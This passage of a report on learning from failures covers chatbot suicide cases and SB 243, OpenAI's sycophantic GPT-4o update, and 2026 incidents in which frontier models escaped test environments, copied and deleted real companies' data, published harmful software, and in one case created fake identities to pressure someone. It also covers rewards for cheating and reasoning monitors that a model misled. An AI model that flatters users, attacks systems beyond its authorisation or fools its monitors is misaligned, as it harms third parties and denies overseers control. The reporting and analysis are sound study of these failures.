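Such cases are hard to interpret because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others, so a list of deaths is not enough to tell whether it caused more suicides than it prevented. But that uncertainty does not excuse a chatbot encouraging a child to die, and a company can prevent much of that encouragement without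 knowing the overall effect.

### California's SB 243

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing suicidal content and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

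Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend entirely on a regulator. This is a strength, given how long the FDA took to act on the Therac-25. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

The protections for children are weaker than they look. Several apply only if the operator knows the user's age, which gives a company some reason not to find out. A reminder every three hours is unlikely to help a teenager in crisis. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He argued that it could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, but two weeks later Character.AI showed that a company could withdraw open-ended chat from minors.

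New York had a narrower law in force by November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Other states took up similar bills in 2026. The laws are industry-wide rules in the states that have them, which puts the response on the third step of the scale.

The laws are too new to count as lasting reform. The 2027 reports will be limited evidence, because a high number of referrals could mean either that the safeguards work well or that many users are in danger. Better evidence would come from court judgments that enforce the laws, and from independent tests of how chatbots respond to a suicidal teenager after hours of conversation. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were weakest in such long conversations. If similar deaths continue and companies respond only with settlements and new reminders, the laws will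 have become nominal controls.

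## Frontier AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Four months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In both cases, most of the public evidence comes from the companies responsible.

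### The update that flattered users

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's first statement on the model's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer review of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of changes.

OpenAI refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and training it towards answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As well as complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their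 anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their explicit complaints were about tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged it, but no test before launch measured it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In relying on users' approval, OpenAI was checking for the fault with a signal that had probably helped to cause it.

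OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. AECL and Boeing needed many months to repair their machines, but OpenAI could act faster because it ran the model on its own servers and could replace every copy at once.

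OpenAI also changed its rules for releasing models:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before launch.
- Testers' own impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers for an extra round of testing.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

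The first rule matters most. OpenAI had previously measured deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, and seldom used the results to stop a release. This rule goes further than Knight Capital's narrow fixes after its 2011 accident, because it could catch faults other than flattery. But OpenAI applies the rule to itself, can drop it at any time, and did not promise to publish a record of blocked launches.

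No outside body investigated the incident. Anyone could see the flattery while the update was live, but only OpenAI had the test results and the testers' comments. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin", welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good engineering review of a service outage. The praise seems deserved, since few companies admit to overruling their own testers, but readers still have to trust OpenAI's selection of the facts.

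### Did the flattery come back?

Going back to the previous version removed the worst of the flattery but probably not all of it. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. If his parents' allegations are true, GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before anyone at OpenAI thought it needed withdrawing.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Their reasons for wanting it back varied, but some plainly missed its warmth. Flattery is harder to get rid of than most faults because a developer that reduces it may lose customers.

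There is no good evidence here that the extreme sycophancy of April 2025 returned, or that the new release rules prevented its return. To judge the rules, outsiders would need the results of the same sycophancy test for each new model, preferably from someone other than OpenAI.

### Break-ins during security tests

The break-ins came to light because a victim noticed one. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had entered its systems, but it did not know which model the agent used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said its own models were responsible, including one it had not released, and that it had reduced their safeguards for a test. The models had escaped from a closed test environment.

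Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on July 23, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases within a day. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

Irregular, an outside firm, built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. When the models reached real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

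Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and copied and deleted some of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The case dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

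On August 6, Meta disclosed a break-in. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing and promised a report after its investigation. On September 18, Google confirmed three break-ins that The Wall Street Journal had already reported. Google had known about them since the end of July but thought it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

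| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known break-ins | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | One | Three, in May 2026 |
| How the company found out | Its own search | Probably from Irregular | From Irregular |
| How the public found out | The company's own reports | The company's statement | A newspaper report |
| The company's explanation | At first mainly a setup error, later also the models' behaviour | A setup error | A setup error, with no fault in the model's aims |
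| Evidence released | A long analysis and the record of one test run | A statement, with a report promised | A statement |

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the same security issues caused the incidents at the other companies, and Irregular notified all of them in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular on July 27, and neither had known about the misconfiguration before that week. So Meta and Google quite possibly learned of their break-ins only because Hugging Face had detected a different one and Anthropic had gone looking for others. This is a good example of firms learning from each other's failures, but the process was fragile, because without Hugging Face's alert staff the tests might still be running with the fault in place.

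### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged break-ins by its models to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It changed its mind in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real, and had pursued their task even when that could cause harm.

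The best evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the original tests and changed the information they were given. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of its reruns, although it had originally looked well behaved because it stopped by itself.

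Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original instructions had never stated which systems were off limits, so a better setup could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic also believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The break-ins required both the setup error and the models' behaviour, so a company that repairs only the setup leaves the behaviour uncorrected.

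In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate case in which Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its tests. One agent had created fake online identities to pressure someone. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain these actions.

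Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier safety reports, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe they could become. This is a little like the early O-ring erosion, which NASA engineers had seen many times before it killed anyone. The comparison is only partly fair, because Anthropic had been trying to reduce the problem. In April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair those that rewarded cheating, since it suspects that such rewards contribute to the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings about flawed tasks, much as staff at the New York Stock Exchange had marked a failed check as resolved.

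### New controls at Anthropic and its testers

Anthropic paused its security tests and added a monitor that watches them live. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and had mostly reviewed only samples of test records after the tests.

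Anthropic also tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a test. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. A safeguard that relies on the model's own account can fail together with the model, just as the Therac-25's dose display read low during an overdose. The live monitor reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested it on the same cases.

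In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what the result means for real systems.

Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now block internet access by default, check the configuration before each test, state clearly what is off limits and monitor the test as it runs. These rules do not apply to other developers' tests. Irregular's repair may have had a wider effect, since several of the largest developers use the firm, though each can change testers at any time.

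Outside scrutiny is also incomplete. Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 test and agreed to give METR access to more records and to employees for an initial eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the Hugging Face break-in in August, though OpenAI left some things undisclosed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

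### Official reactions

Officials have concentrated on OpenAI. House Democrats questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic in August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. Even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed in Congress, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

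The White House preferred self-regulation. By early October, companies were beginning to adopt a voluntary safety framework from President Trump, and the press had reported a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

California has gone furthest. Its 2025 law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 16 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had obstructed his investigations and lacked proper safeguards (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over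 AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta had said in September that his team was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). A judgment against OpenAI would pressure its competitors but not directly bind them.

In early August, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand access to frontier models and to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The unit that exercises these powers had only 36 people, The Next Web reported. The powers also have a gap, because a company's duties begin only when it puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This gap could also matter for Anthropic, whose break-ins all happened in tests it normally runs before a release.

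None of these responses has yet produced a binding rule on how developers must isolate or monitor their tests. There is also no agreed standard for when to disclose such behaviour, which OpenAI has acknowledged, according to PYMNTS. Without one, Google was free to stay silent for seven weeks. Reporting duties and outside evaluators placed inside the companies might change this.

### Early learning or repeated failure?

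*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wanted OpenAI to publish far more details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". The later disclosures partly met that hope. Nobody is known to have died, and Anthropic searched for failures that the victims had not noticed. It then replaced a comfortable explanation with an embarrassing one, which makes the new one more believable. AECL did nothing comparable during the 19 months of the Therac-25 overdoses.

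The case for pessimism is that several of the world's best-funded AI developers had similar failures, and that Meta and Google publicly attributed theirs to a faulty test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Developers who look no further than the test setup tend to fix only that. AECL similarly redesigned its microswitches, which probably left the real fault untouched.

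Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model stopped once it had determined that the companies were real, and that Google says the break-ins caused no damage and does not consider them misalignment. The model's stopping supports Google's view, but Anthropic's research model also stopped, and the reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Google's conclusion would be much more convincing if the company published reruns of its own.

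These break-ins are not so far a case of failures being accepted as normal. The known cases in Irregular's tests apparently all happened before anyone had identified the fault, so the announcements from July to September reflect late discovery more than ignored warnings. A similar break-in in 2027 would be much harder to excuse because the fault is now known.

It is too early to call the response to either case durable. OpenAI's release rules are 19 months old and depend on the company keeping its word, while the new testing practices have existed for about three months. Both responses are still patches on the four-step scale, although Anthropic's has begun to extend to the firms that test its models.

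## What statistics and experiments show about learning from failure

The AI break-ins of 2026 were partly near misses, because they could have done far more damage than they did. Experiments suggest that people are often reassured by near misses that they should treat as warnings. To study how organisations and governments learn from failure, researchers mostly use records of rocket launches, flights, drug safety and news coverage. These records cover many more failures than a few famous cases can, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

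### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. Both the students and the NASA staff did this, so experience of spaceflight apparently did little to prevent it.

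In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. That could be sensible, since a danger that repeatedly causes no harm may be smaller than it seemed. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds of harm. Giving managers the correct probability may therefore not help much, because they may already know it.

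The results support part of Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance, in which each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The experiments cannot test the rest of her account, because participants rated a fictional manager once rather than working for years under a launch schedule.

Similar results have come from other groups. In a study of 142 pilots, participants read about fictional pilots who took off into doubtful weather without an instrument rating. They treated close calls much like safe flights, according to PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, argues that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. That may overstate how well professionals respond, since Newswise's *Disaster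 near misses can produce sense of security* reports that in research on floods and hurricanes, both risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

### When a near miss works as a warning

If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is well protected, or that it was nearly destroyed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first reading a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one.

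How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. Dillon believes the interpretation mainly changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, not how likely they think the event is.

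A near-miss report should describe the harm that nearly followed. Users of the Therac-20 radiation machine, for instance, might have taken its blown fuses more seriously if they had read in a report that the hardware had just prevented an overdose.

The same wording will not work equally well on everyone. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures how readily someone sees a near miss as a warning. Scores predicted how people responded to a fictional disaster. But organisations usually make decisions in groups, and Dillon points out that researchers do not yet know which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences discuss a risk.

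Most of this evidence also comes from hypothetical choices. Evidence from real evacuations is more encouraging. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left their homes for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which Dillon cites, found that this needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. AIHA calls the near-miss research "unequivocal", which seems too strong.

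### What rocket launches appear to show

In 2002 a piece of foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. After foam destroyed Columbia the next year, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Vinit Desai, a management researcher, attributes the difference to NASA considering the first flight a success and the second a failure.

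Desai and Peter Madsen studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. After a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

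Madsen and Desai estimated these percentages from how fast the statistical benefit of past experience faded, not by testing engineers' memories. If 89 percent of the benefit survives each year, half of it is gone after about six years and more than two-thirds after ten. Even on this favourable estimate, what an organisation learns from a failure would not last as long as the price bands introduced after the flash crash already have.

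### Why the statistics can mislead

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a flaw in the usual way of measuring such learning. Researchers take a long list of attempts and fit an equation of this kind:

chance of failure = constant + *a* × (successes so far) + *b* × (failures so far)

Researchers interpret a negative *b* as learning, because past failures then seem to make new ones less likely. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so that no learning was possible. The equation still produced a significantly negative *b*.

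Every attempt after the first failure, up to and including the second failure, has exactly one earlier failure behind it. All of these attempts succeed except the last, because the stretch ends at the next failure. Within the stretch, failure therefore occurs only when the count of past successes is highest, so the equation estimates that successes raise the risk. Because the real risk is constant, the equation has to offset this apparent rise with an estimate that past failures lower the risk.

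The running totals also make the standard test of statistical significance unreliable. A streak of good or bad luck stays in the totals forever, so chance results look significant far more often than the expected 5 percent of the time.

Bennett and Snyder then studied US liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. They found strong signs of learning when they applied the usual equation to the hospitals' records. But the effect was about twice as large when they applied it to random data built to resemble those records.

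An alternative method counts only failures among the last few attempts. In simulations, it correctly distinguished data with learning from data without it. Applied to more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011, it gave no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a death in one operation was associated with a risk of death 0.74 percentage points higher in the next, against a base of about 1.1 percent, although the margin of error was wide.

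This is a narrow test of learning. A hospital may need months to change a procedure. The analysis also adjusts for the calendar year, so it would largely miss improvements that all hospitals made together, and those matter most for lasting reform.

Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those with a similar equation, so the figures of 89 and 34 percent are probably best treated as rough. They do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which use various controls that may reduce the problem. There may also be a simpler bias, because organisations that fail repeatedly can lose their funding, which would leave the more reliable ones in the later data even if no one had learned anything.

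The critique won the journal Strategy Science's best paper award for 2026. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the committee argued that qualitative studies are more informative here than large samples unless researchers apply the suggested remedies. The award is not new evidence, but the committee's argument is a good reason not to dismiss detailed case histories just because there are few of them.

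### Airlines and varied causes

How much failures differ may matter more than how many there are. In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes later had lower accident rates than those whose errors were alike. They suggest that varied causes force a broader and deeper search, while similar ones invite a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot.

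*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild, 2000), an earlier working paper, limits the finding. Only specialist airlines learned from the variety of their own accidents. Generalist airlines benefited from other companies' experience and from better technology.

Bennett and Snyder say the airline study uses a similar method. The flaw may matter less here because the main result concerns the mix of causes, not a running total of failures. The explanation also fits some better-documented cases. AECL blamed a faulty microswitch after one Therac-25 overdose, and Boeing and the FAA focused on how pilots should respond after the first 737 MAX crash.

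### Drug companies and forgetting

Pamela Haunschild later studied with Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler why organisations that have learned something go back to their old ways. They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies, which is more convincing than testing it on NASA's history again. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). A serious error could mean withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get FDA approval or having to add a prominent warning to the label.

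In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that after a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. They interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The effect on safety weakened over time, which let other priorities return and lead to new errors. Polidoro said that no company in the sample was equally good at innovation and safety. The reasons the researchers give for this forgetting include staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error.

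These measures of attention are indirect. A company might run more trials because the FDA demands them, and file fewer patents because it has lost income from a withdrawn drug. Eight years is also a short time to observe a full cycle of learning and forgetting. Still, the study suggests that a company's promise to put safety first is most reliable just after an accident and becomes less reliable over time.

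### Governments after disasters

Companies can change their own practices, but a government usually has to set industry-wide rules. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland compares how different areas of US policy respond to catastrophes. He counted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 to see whether disasters prompted the kind of discussion that could lead to learning.

Of 376 stories about hurricanes, all but 13 were about a particular storm. Earthquakes got steadier attention, with 210 of 345 stories not tied to a particular earthquake. But only 5 percent of the hurricane stories and 9 percent of the earthquake stories discussed mitigation, which means reducing damage beforehand through measures such as building codes or limits on where people can build.

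Congress wrote disaster mitigation into law, notably in 1988 and 2000. Between 1988 and mid-1996, however, federal spending on the main mitigation programme was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. States had to prepare plans to get the money, but this control was close to nominal, because the plans were often a formality and the funded projects had little to do with them. Birkland concluded that officials' behaviour had not changed, because they gained more politically from generous relief after a disaster than from preventing damage.

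Birkland also describes the end of a promising programme, Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in 2001. The Bush administration called it ineffective and ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. The programme was too new for firm evidence of whether it worked. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress, and partly because few local supporters defended it. A mandate would not have guaranteed its success, since budget cuts also weakened the programme under the 2000 law.

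DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues note in *During Disaster* (2021) that many disasters never change the government's agenda, and that opportunities for reform tend to come after experience has accumulated rather than after a single event. School shootings get intense attention but do not often change policy, because rival groups use the moment to promote competing explanations. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even passing a new law does not prove that a government has learned, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes.

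DeLeo and colleagues also compared case numbers for several infectious diseases with mentions of those diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. Covid-19 profoundly affected the agendas of both the media and Congress, but by the time they wrote, it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar threats.

How often crises lead to new regulation is still uncertain. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) draw on studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They wanted to know how rules change, not how often, so they chose mostly cases in which rules had changed. The chapter suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to little new regulation, and cites the US Acid Rain Program as a major reform that no crisis preceded.

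Pressure for reform can also produce reforms that address the wrong risks. *Regulatory Failures and Regulatory Solutions* (2009) examines Australian reforms after an industrial explosion, terrorist attacks and a corporate collapse. In each case, political pressure influenced the accepted account of what had gone wrong, and that account affected which risks companies reduced.

### How far this applies to automated systems

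The near-miss experiments probably apply best to automated systems, because people still decide what to do after a program avoids an accident only by luck. Statistical findings about organisations are harder to transfer. Schulze, Barlow and Angus observe in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Frontier AI does not fit that description well. Anthropic, for example, had every record of its models' break-ins and still changed its main explanation for them within two months.

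Software may also change how organisations forget. An automatic limit keeps working even if nobody remembers why it is there, whereas a launch team loses knowledge as people leave. But someone could later remove or alter the limit without understanding its purpose. Knight Capital did something similar in 2005, when it moved the counter that made an unused program stop sending orders. None of these studies measures that kind of forgetting.

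Accident rates do not show whether a control is still in use, because better technology can reduce accidents even as people stop following a rule. Richards and colleagues' study of the AI Incident Database does not show this either, because it counted what organisations said after failures.

A more direct study would list the serious failures in an industry over several decades, record which controls followed, and note when anyone repealed, waived or stopped enforcing them. Researchers could then estimate how long controls last, including those still in force when the study ends, with the methods medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The list would also have to include failures that led to no inquiry or rule, which are the hardest to find.

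## Which features separated lasting reforms from forgotten failures

Until someone carries out such a study, the closest substitute is to compare the reforms one by one. In the reforms that lasted, an official body could bind every firm in the industry, and the firms that paid for the control had little reason to keep fighting it. Deaths and publicity explain why reforms began better than they explain why reforms survived.

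One failure can lead to several reforms with different outcomes, so each reform has its own row. "Cause agreed" means that the cause was agreed at the time of the reform.

| Reform | Severity of the failure | Visibility | Cause agreed | Remedy ready | Body able to bind the industry | Who pays | Acts automatically | Performance measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits on single stocks | No deaths, brief market collapse | High | No | Yes | SEC | Exchanges and trading firms, within existing systems | Yes | Quarterly and yearly | Lasting reform |
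| Trading database | Same crash | High | No | Partly | SEC | Exchanges and brokers | No | Costs more than benefits | Industry-wide rule |
| Market Access Rule | Same crash, later Knight's $460 million loss | High within finance | Partly | Yes | SEC | Brokers | Yes, once installed | By each firm, yearly | Lasting reform |
| Regulation SCI | Knight's loss | High within finance | Yes | Partly | SEC | Exchanges and other market operators | No | Firms report disruptions | Industry-wide rule that omits most brokers |
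| Regulation AT | Flash crash and Knight's loss | High within finance | Partly | Yes | CFTC | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Yes, as proposed | Never in force | No change for trading firms, broad rules for exchanges |
| Therac-25 refit | Three deaths | Low | Yes, for two faults | Yes | FDA | Manufacturer | Yes | No | Patch |
| Medical device reporting and design duties | Many device failures, some fatal | Moderate | Varied | Partly | Congress and FDA | Manufacturers and hospitals | No | Partly, through recalls | Lasting reform |
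| MCAS repair | 346 deaths | Very high | Yes | Yes | FAA | Boeing | Yes | Through the safety record | Patch |
| 2020 aircraft certification act | 346 deaths | Very high | Yes | Partly | Congress and FAA | Manufacturers and FAA | No | Inspector general's audits | Industry-wide rule |
| Crash-reporting order | One death in Tempe, other crashes | High | Varied | Yes | NHTSA | Car companies | No | Partly | Industry-wide rule |
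| Sanctions for invented citations | No deaths, wasted time and lost cases | High | Yes | Yes | Courts | Offending lawyers and their opponents | No | By an outside tracker | Industry-wide rule, uneven enforcement |
| Companion chatbot laws | Suicides, with the chatbots' role in dispute | High | No | Partly | State legislatures | Chatbot operators | Partly | From July 2027 | Industry-wide rule in some states |
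| OpenAI's release rules | Flattery, no proven deaths | High | Mostly | Partly | None at the time | OpenAI | No | Not in public | Patch |
| Isolation of Anthropic's security tests | Break-ins, no known deaths | High | No | Yes | EU AI Office, in part | Anthropic and its testers | Yes | By Anthropic | Patch |

### Deaths and publicity

Deaths can contribute to lasting reform, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Congress would probably not have rewritten aircraft certification without the 346 deaths on the two 737 MAX flights. But the direct result of the Therac-25 overdoses, which killed three people, was a patch to one product. Stocks still have price limits 16 years after the flash crash, in which nobody died.

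Research on natural disasters suggests the same thing. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that graded their own disaster policies from 1 to 5 on 22 activities between 2007 and 2015. Countries that had more disasters than usual, or deadlier and costlier ones, did not improve their policies more than others. If anything, they improved slightly less. Floods and storms killed 15 people in Canada during the study period, well below its long-term average, and 21 in Australia, almost three times its average. Neither country's policy changed noticeably.

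One weakness of the study is that governments scored themselves. Governments like to report progress, and the researchers validated the scores of only two countries. Software failures may also work differently from floods. The study is still a useful check because it includes countries where a disaster changed nothing, which collections of famous cases usually leave out.

Publicity is a better predictor of reform, at least at the start. In course notes on Birkland's work, Mowl writes that visible, concentrated and symbolic events mobilise people more easily than diffuse ones with complicated technical causes. Most failures of automated systems have complicated technical causes, which may be one reason so few lead to general rules. The flash crash was unusual because anyone could understand a $40 share selling for a penny. The Therac-25, by contrast, burned patients one at a time, in hospitals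 that mostly did not know about each other's cases.

But the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* were also easy to understand and made news around the world, and lawyers still kept filing more of them. Knight's loss was notorious among brokers, yet Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch soon had serious control failures too.

### An agreed cause and a ready remedy

Agreement on the cause of a failure matters much less for a control that limits harm than for a repair aimed at one cause. The exchanges could introduce trading pauses before anyone had explained the flash crash, because a limit on price movements works whatever the cause. A repair works only if it addresses the right cause, and AECL's redesign of the Therac-25's microswitches probably did not. The FDA eventually insisted on such a control for the Therac-25, in the form of hardware that would stop the beam even if the software had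 further faults.

Nor is an agreed cause enough. Judges knew from the beginning why lawyers were citing imaginary cases.

Birkland lists four conditions for policy change after a disaster: media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. Existing ideas helped after the flash crash, because the exchanges already had market-wide halts and could adapt them to single stocks. But remedies also existed in cases that turned out badly. The Therac-20 had the interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked, Citigroup's New York desk had the block that its London desk needed, and free tools can check whether a court decision exists.

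### Someone to impose the control and someone to check it

A body with power over the whole industry backed every lasting reform. This is partly true by definition, since a reform counts as lasting only if it binds everyone. But such a body often existed and did little. The FDA required interlocks on one machine without making them a general rule, NHTSA left safety assessments for self-driving cars voluntary, and the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT.

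A rule also has to be enforced to produce lasting reform. The Market Access Rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight failed, yet Knight lacked the controls the rule required. The rule became a lasting reform because regulators went on penalising brokers for the next 14 years.

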